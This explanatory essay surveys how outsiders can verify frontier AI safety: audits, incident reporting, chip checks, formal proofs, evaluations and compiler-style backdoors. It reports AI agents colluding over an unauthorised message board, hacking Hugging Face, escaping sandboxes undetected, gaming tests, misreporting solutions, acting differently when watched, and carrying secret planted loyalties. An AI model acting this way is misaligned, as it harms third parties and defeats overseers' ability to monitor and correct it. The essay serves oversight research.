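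| Subject and publication date | What METR had | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment risk, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part, but did neither |
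| Speed of AI research, 5 November 2026 | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say that it had |

The third study ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times. Its staff saw figures for training compute, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. According to a METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes, they also saw benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

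Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse METR's individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore depended on Anthropic's measurements of its own models, and would have had few ways to notice if somebody at the company had altered the scores.

METR still learned things from inside access that nobody could have learned from the public models. Anthropic told METR when each model became available to most employees, so METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. With the unreleased models included, a lasting change in the rate of progress looked more plausible than a single jump.

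METR could also compare employees' impressions with the company's measurements. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. One researcher said that AI help had led colleagues to test many more ideas, including some they would once have skipped because they required a day or two of programming. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Most of the METR team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

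### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

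Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't tell whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions METR drew from it. METR said readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason is plausible. Anyone who wants to know why a company's research has sped up needs to know which methods are working, and a rival could copy those methods. The LessWrong commenter had hoped that safety work would be separate from the secrets of building AI, but in this case some of the evidence of danger would also show rivals how to speed up their research. This conflict is smaller for other safety questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents might go rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing further from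 readers that was important to its conclusions.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

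The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because 2 is the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's own safety policy. As Cotra explains, the company meets that threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause. People who read only the public report would have thought that Anthropic was safely below the threshold. The public sentence was defensible as a statement of the central estimate, so nobody could have shown that it was misleading without seeing the private version.

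Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for METR's unredacted report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work hard for others to verify, which she called "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material but could still give his committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

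Byrne's argument is strong. Fear of helping competitors justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but a parliamentary committee does not build AI. Anthropic could reply that each new reader might leak the evidence, but it would then have to explain why it accepted that risk with METR's staff but not with elected representatives.

### Leaks, independence and cost

Giving outside auditors access to a company's secrets creates a real risk of leaks. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security. If five auditors each had an independent 2% chance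 of leaking a company's secrets in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10%. Auditors can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material only on the company's premises.

Auditors also need to be free to give bad news. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. But it depends on Anthropic for access, and a company can choose not to invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it.

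Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture had formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help clients adopt Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the product's reputation. Financial auditors have had similar conflicts of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that were badly misleading. Auditors have less reason to please a company if a regulator chooses them and the company can't dismiss them.

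Officials can have conflicts of interest too. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of another parliamentary committee complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research.

Companies sometimes object that audits cost too much. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time, which is a trivial expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Employees also spent time preparing data and sitting for interviews, and an audit that delayed a release could cost far more. The objection is stronger for small developers, but lawmakers can exempt them.

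### Incidents and whistleblowers

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody was looking for, whereas an audit covers a fixed period and is mostly limited to questions that somebody thought to ask. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and then hacked Hugging Face. In a letter of 4 September, the chair asked the British government what rules required a company to report such an incident, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

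Companies don't always report incidents promptly when reporting is voluntary. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work together on their tasks. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did. The British government's AI Security Institute also had an accident during a security test, when AI agents created fake human identities and used them to deceive people. Inspectors who test dangerous abilities therefore need to report their own accidents too.

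A duty to report works only if the law defines an incident well. California's law covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, though it separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. An incident in which agents hack a website without hurting anybody might not qualify. Developers also can't report incidents they don't notice, so a company with poor monitoring may report the fewest.

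Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knows but has not disclosed. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. That month, outsiders learned from one person, Jan Leike, about his safety team's problems with access to compute.

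California now bars large AI developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires the companies to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on more general laws. Employees' silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since they may be loyal, frightened or unaware of what other teams are doing.

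### Counting chips and checking their work

Audits and whistleblowers depend on people inside the company. Large computing clusters are easier to find from outside, because they use a lot of electricity and need specialised chips from a few manufacturers. Hibbard's 2003 chip certificates relied on the same fact.

An inspector can start by estimating how long a data center would take to reach the computing thresholds set in law. For example, 10,000 chips that are each capable of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day. At that rate, they would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations, above which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and about 289 days to reach 10^26, the threshold in California's law.

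This sets an upper limit on what the developer could have trained, but it does not show what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. During training, each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights it holds in memory. The fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if the weights change at all, and it can't be used to recover them. The developer later declares its training runs and keeps the data and code needed to repeat them. Inspectors choose some chips at random, repeat a short stretch of the declared training, and check whether they get the same fingerprints.

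If a developer secretly used 1% of its chips for an undeclared run, checking 300 chips at random would catch at least one of the chips involved about 95% of the time. If it used 0.1%, the same check would succeed only about 26% of the time. The inspectors could repeat the calculation on a machine that both sides trusted and that reported only whether the fingerprints matched. They would learn whether the developer had told the truth without learning its methods, which eases the conflict between secrecy and verification more than a promise of confidentiality could.

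Chip checks can't cover chips that inspectors don't know about, and a matching fingerprint shows only that a company ran the program it declared, which could still be unsafe. A better training method also lets a developer do more with the same chips, so inspectors who only counted operations could have missed the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which METR does not attribute to faster growth in compute.

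Countries that don't trust one another would want several kinds of check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six that are largely independent, so a cheat who evaded one might still be caught by another. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They thought states could eventually verify an agreement this way, but much of the equipment still needs research and development.

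### What officials may inspect

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the strongest legal powers to inspect advanced AI. Under the EU's AI Act it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

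American states rely more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow their safety policies. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires an independent audit.

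| Place | What officials can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Documents, access to the model, source code | Exemption for research and testing before release |
| California | Published safety policies, risk summaries, reports of serious incidents within 15 days | No routine inspection of models |
| New York | Safety policies, reports of incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
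| United Kingdom | Tests of models that developers agree to submit | Developers can refuse |

California lets a developer redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information, and must keep the full text for five years. Investigators can then check the original if they later suspect that the company hid something embarrassing.

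Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to require testing, so developers can refuse it. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the institute. On 3 December, a minister answered an MP's question about Anthropic without mentioning the refusal, saying that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (*USA*, Reed and Elmore, 2026).

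The EU's powers may soon be seriously tested. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contained and tested their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month, after both had disclosed hacking by their AI agents.

*The Next Web* reported in October that some lawyers thought the AI Act did not cover such testing, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Lawmakers had a good reason for the exemption, since researchers could hardly study a dangerous model if they first had to meet every requirement for a finished product. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test met that description once the agents broke into somebody else's computers.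 If the lawyers are right, European officials can inspect the model a company sells but may be unable to inspect the stronger one its researchers are using to build the next.

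## Whether proofs or tests can show that a system is safe

An inspector with access to a developer's unreleased model still has to work out whether it is safe. The Singularity Institute hoped to do this with a mathematical proof. Developers now mostly run tests, but the newest models often detect that they may be in a test.

### Proving that a goal stays fixed

A seed AI would rewrite itself many times, so a tiny chance of error in each rewrite would add up. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goal, the goal would have a 37% chance of surviving a million rewrites. Tests would rarely catch such a rare error, but a valid proof could rule it out for every rewrite at once. Chip makers already used proofs for a similar reason, and Intel began using them more after a division error in its Pentium chip cost it $475 million in 1994.

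By 2005 the Institute planned to build an AI along with a proof that its main goal would never change, however much the rest of the AI changed. Hibbard called this an interesting idea that December, although the Institute had published no details. He thought a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel was an obstacle. In 1931 Gödel proved that some true statements can't be proved from any consistent set of axioms that a machine could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic. Hibbard also cited the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that a machine based on such axioms must be less capable than a person. He reasoned that an AI with a proof about its goal would probably have to be that kind of machine, so it would be less capable than people.

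The objection fails as Hibbard stated it. The Institute needed to prove only one statement about one program, and it could choose a program that made the proof possible. No general method can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, but a beginner can prove that a program counting down from ten will stop. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires.

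Engineers can prove things about a machine that doesn't use proofs itself. For example, they can prove that a lift's doors stay shut between floors. An AI could likewise guess and learn from experience while the proof covered only the code that protected its goal. One weakness of Penrose's argument is that it requires people to know that their own reasoning is consistent.

The main difficulty arises when an AI has to approve its own replacement. Suppose it switches to a new version only after proving that the new version will act safely. It can't work through everything a cleverer successor might do, so it has to argue more generally that the successor will be safe because it acts only after proving that an action is safe. To make that argument, the AI has to assume that anything the successor proves is true.

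A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this step if both versions use the same axioms. Löb showed that if a system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove that sentence for every P could prove it for "0 = 1", and would then also prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true.

The AI can vouch for a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can vouch only for one with even weaker axioms. Suppose the first version starts with 100 levels of axioms and each rewrite uses up one. At 1,000 rewrites a day, the pace Yudkowsky had imagined for a seed AI, the levels would run out in less than two and a half hours.

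Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) and found several partial solutions. A system that trusts itself too easily can have a different problem, which is that it puts off its task forever. For example, an AI that must press a button at some point might prove that its successor will press it, and so leave the button alone. If every successor reasons the same way, the button is never pressed. In *Logical Induction* (2016), other MIRI researchers showed that a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims can learn to trust its later judgements, though their method is far too slow to use.

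Löb's theorem doesn't stop a person from checking the first version, because the person can use stronger axioms than the AI does. But people would have to check every later version too, or trust the AI to do it. The Institute also assumed that an AI would have a definite goal for the proof to describe, but nobody can yet find a modern model's goals among its billions of weights.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

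Karnofsky's doubts about the Institute in 2012 were based partly on a comment by Wei Dai, a programmer known for work on cryptography. Wei Dai feared that researchers would prove a design safe and then discover a mistake in the proof or in its formal definition of "safety". In the comment, which appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he added that this "happens a lot in cryptography", even after decades of research on how to write such proofs.

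Security proofs can miss attacks on real programs, as happened with SSH, a system that administrators use to control distant computers. In 2002 three cryptographers published proofs that slightly modified versions of SSH's encryption were secure. In 2009 another team recovered small pieces of messages that SSH had encrypted, using an attack that the proofs did not cover. The proofs treated each message as if it arrived whole, but real programs read the message's length first and reacted to it.

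Karnofsky thought Wei Dai had understated the danger. Programmers might fail to express their values correctly, or express them perfectly and find that the values were catastrophic. The AI might also have a mistaken picture of the world that nobody noticed until it had changed a great deal. Cryptographers can repair a scheme after somebody breaks it, but Karnofsky expected a plan to fail if its authors had to bet everything on it without trying it first.

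One LessWrong reader replied that a careful team might fail, but that not trying was even worse. Another reader thought the easiest way to build an evil AI was to attempt a Friendly one and "get the sign of something wrong". OpenAI researchers made a sign error in 2019 while training a version of GPT-2 on people's ratings. The model learned overnight to produce the sexually explicit text that the raters had marked lowest. The researchers found the mistake when they woke up, and fixed it.

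### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues proposed a way to use proofs with modern AI. Their approach needs a model of the world, which describes how the AI's actions affect things outside it, and a specification, which defines the effects that people would accept. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in every situation the world model allows. If the verifier cannot prove this with certainty, it can instead prove an upper limit on the probability of harm.

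Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump. The world model describes how food and insulin change a patient's blood sugar, and the specification says that blood sugar must never fall below a set level. The verifier proves that the AI's doses will keep the patient above that level. If the patient then catches an illness that the world model leaves out, they may still die even though the proof is valid.

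In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubted that anyone could model things as complicated as human bodies accurately enough to prove that an AI would not harm them. A designer can respond by using a cautious world model that allows for more possibilities than will ever occur. But if the model allows for too many, the AI won't be able to prove that anything useful is safe.

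Even a computer can behave differently from its mathematical description. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard fooled image-recognition networks that verification software had certified as resistant to small changes in a picture. The certificates assumed exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers.

Britain's ARIA put £59 million into a programme, led by Dalrymple, to develop tools for this approach. Since then, the most progress has been in finding proofs. A reader in the 2012 discussion had suggested that people might first build AIs that were much better than humans at formal reasoning but could not improve themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to turn it into steps that a computer can check. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had started the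 same job in 2024 with five years of funding.

A shortage of skilled provers is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was in 2024, and writing the specification is now a bigger obstacle. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line whose meaning mathematicians have agreed on for centuries, but nobody has a comparable statement of "this AI will not harm people". Hibbard's proposed law used "human happiness" as its specification, a choice he later admitted was a mistake. AI could help researchers draft specifications and look for loopholes in them, but people would still have to decide what they wanted.

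Proofs are more promising for the ordinary software around a model than for the model itself. A developer might prove that a program never sends data to an address outside an approved list, which is a precise claim even if nobody understands how the model inside works. The proof would still depend on assumptions about the hardware and the other programs on the machine.

A small program can confirm every step of a machine-checked proof, so an inspector can accept a proof from a company or an AI without trusting either. The inspector still has to read the statement being proved carefully, because the program can't check whether it is the right thing to prove.

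### What recent tests measured

Developers can't prove much about a whole model, so they place it in situations where it might misbehave and count how often it does. Kovacs reported an encouraging result in November 2026 in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Anthropic had put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

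The UK's AI Security Institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a second program watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. No earlier model had reached 15%. The figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, or 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. Anthropic's 3.1% is evidence of how often the model breaks the rules, while AISI's 45% is evidence of how well it can break them if it tries. A model can become more dangerous even if it breaks the rules less often, because it may also get better at breaking them undetected.

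Test results also depend on noticing the misbehavior. AISI tested its cheating monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, but it still describes the cheating rates it found as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases.

### Models that notice the test

A good test score is harder to interpret when a model can recognize that it is being tested, because it may behave differently at other times. This ability is called evaluation awareness. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs. According to 凤凰网科技, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

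A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior. In Anthropic's own audits, investigators looked for cases where the possibility did affect behavior. They used tools for reading a model's internal activity to find signs that it privately treated a situation as a test and let that shape an important choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

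To see why that matters, suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves at some fixed rate when it doesn't. The table shows how high that rate would have to be to produce Anthropic's 3.1%.

| Share of scenarios the model recognises as tests | Misbehavior when it does not recognise a test |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise about 92% of the scenarios to hide a rate as high as the 39% that Anthropic measured for Mythos 5. The table shows that the 3.1% alone can rule out little. It does not estimate how Mythos 5.2 behaves in real use, because the assumption is extreme and the 43% and 96% come from other tests.

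A better approach is to change what the model knows about the test and see whether its behavior changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. The task offered a shortcut, which Fable 5.2 took in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, it took the shortcut in only 7%. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

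The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It also showed that Fable 5.2, which seemed almost unbelievably honest on most of the tasks, in some runs described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. A tester who believed the description would have recorded a good result.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted scores substantially in one direction, and giving it a false purpose shifted them in the other. The line that peralice added also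 mentioned what the benchmark measured, so that result may be compatible with this one.

Evaluation awareness may raise or lower a model's score, depending on what the model guesses the testers want, so an inspector can't correct for it by marking every score down a little.

Watching real use avoids some of this. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behavior (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). But monitors often rely on the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that this reasoning is becoming less dependable. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Models still struggle to leave something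 out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words, so monitoring remains useful for long tasks.

### What happened when tests went wrong

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when the company's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for Hugging Face's messaging system. Some also copied private test data into a public collection. No OpenAI customer data was affected.

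*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. They were supposed to be working separately, but they divided up the work, shared what they found and sometimes called themselves a "swarm".

OpenAI thinks impossible tasks were a major cause. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most agents had already found the required answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not contain.

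Some of the agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and left. Another recognized that it had no permission to attack a real company and paused, but it resumed when an agent with no authority over it wrote "GO". A developer that had tested one agent at a time could have missed this, because the agent resumed in response to another agent's message.

OpenAI had not given these agents all the protections it gives its customers. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. That is good news for customers, but it means that much of the safety came from protections outside the model, which researchers had left out while testing its most dangerous abilities.

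OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitoring for exactly this kind of behavior during the investigation, and a known incident is easier to catch than a new one.

People at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. One team noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not realise how significant it was. The company had the evidence and did not act on it, a failure of competence that is worrying even if its intentions were good.

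OpenAI paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in tests and training where they use tools. After a severe alert, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. The pause came only after the attack, but it is stronger evidence of good faith than another report would have been because it delayed the company's research.

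Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one per 47,000. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 98% chance of missing a failure that rare. The search missed the fourth, which came to light after Anthropic gathered more transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

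In AISI's own accident that month, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst part of the accident, it used fake accounts to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, though AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behavior as evidence of a serious fault even if the model says it thought nothing was real. Mythos 5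 had behaved badly in the real world and explained this by saying it was in a test, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave well because it has spotted a test.

Newer models did better on the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved the models or because the models detected the evaluation. A good score is consistent with both explanations.

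After these incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with a chain of claims, including that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and lists undetected evaluation awareness as one thing that could make the rating wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is still low, but thinks such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes". Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the total risk is too high. Outsiders can check the data, but there is no agreed method for deriving a rating of "low" from them.

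## Whether safeguards can bind the people who run them

Most of those data come from tests that a developer runs on its own computers. Anyone who controls those computers may be able to change a result, switch off a monitor, or swap in a different model after the tests. An outsider who relies on such a safeguard still has to trust whoever could remove or fake it. Programmers have known a simple example of this problem since 1984.

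### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, published a lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), about a compiler he had altered. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the binary code that a computer runs. Thompson first made the compiler add a hidden flaw whenever it translated Unix's login program. The flawed program accepted each user's real password and also one that Thompson knew, so he could log in as anybody. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would soon have noticed the change.

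So Thompson made a second alteration, which relied on the fact that a compiler is itself a program and that programmers usually compile a new version with the old one. It made the compiler recognise its own source code and put both alterations back whenever it compiled that code. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted both alterations from the source. This left "no trace in source anywhere", so a programmer could read every line of the compiler and the login program, recompile both, and still end up with the flaw.

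Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely create themselves. He could have put a similar flaw in the instructions built into a chip, where it would be even harder to find.

### Wheeler's second compiler

In 2005, the security researcher David A. Wheeler published a way to catch the trick, and he extended it in 2009. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains the method. In the simplest case, a checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler made by somebody else. The result is a new compiler that should do the same job as the suspect, though its binary code will differ because two compilers rarely translate a program identically. The checker then uses the new compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, this second result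 should match it bit for bit.

A hidden alteration in the suspect compiler would show up as a difference unless the second compiler reproduced it. An attacker therefore has to corrupt both compilers, but the checker can choose or write the second one after the attack. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one with a deliberate hidden flaw.

The method still requires trust. People who relied on one supplier's honesty now rely on two suppliers not having colluded, and on nobody else having corrupted both. That is much easier to believe, especially if the two are rivals. Passing the test shows only that the compiler matches its source code, so somebody still has to read that code and decide whether it does anything bad.

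When Wheeler announced his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, on a security mailing list, Evron (2009) replied that the chain of trust could go on forever, and that at some point "you take something on blind faith". Wheeler answered that "compiler" could cover many other components, so a checker could test those too. He accepts that everyone has to trust other people and objects only to trust that nobody can independently verify. Hardware remains difficult because two chips are harder to compare than two files. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a processor sabotaged by a change that a single employee at a chip factory could make.

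### When AI builds and checks AI

Thompson's trick needs a tool that helps to make its own successor, and AI developers now have one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Other AI agents do most of the reviewing. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, at most about one in a million of all transcripts. AI agents also produce some of the tests for new models and summarise the results. People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, but they increasingly depend on AI for the information they use to make them.

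Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about a model whose bad goals nobody intended. Such a model could leave its successor with bad goals too, by sabotaging the successor's tests or influencing its training. A person who planted a goal in a model on purpose could pass it to later models in the same way.

Wheeler's test does not transfer easily to AI. If a developer retrained a model with help from a rival's AI, the new weights would differ from the originals even without tampering, and nobody could tell which differences mattered. Shavit's method of repeating part of a declared training run would not detect tampering in the data, because the repeat would use the same data.

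### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Yudkowsky thought that people able to build a safe AI would not use it selfishly, while Hibbard expected its owners to decide whom it served. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes what could happen if even one leader of an AI company or a government did use such an AI selfishly.

Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign, and workers can strike. A ruler who replaced these people with obedient AI would no longer need their consent. A head of state might openly demand such obedience, for example by insisting that military robots follow the commander-in-chief. A few people might also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, break into other people's systems or plan a takeover.

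The danger closest to Thompson's compiler is a hidden loyalty, where someone trains a model to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Suppose AI agents have taken over most of the work of building new models, and a chief executive tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him or her. That model helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on. Several generations later, the company sells a model to the army, which tests it and finds nothing wrong. By then no employee needs to know about the plot, so there may be nobody to expose it.

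Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how many leaders would want to do this. They think it would take AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. They also think that secretly planting a sophisticated loyalty in a leading model was very difficult in 2025, partly because it took a lot of technical work. That protection weakens as AI takes over the work.

Someone plotting an AI-enabled coup would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *AI-enabled coups*, points out that the plotter could not easily use people to control the AI during the coup, so an AI with its own goals might keep the power it had seized. That risk should deter a cautious plotter, but the public would lose whether the plotter or the AI ended up in power.

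### Whether anyone would notice the tampering

Ordinary testing can miss a hidden loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three fairly small models to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would benefit one politician. In other conversations the models behaved normally. Auditors who could only talk to the models tried five techniques. They found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what situation would activate it. Once they knew the politician's name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model, and most did worse.

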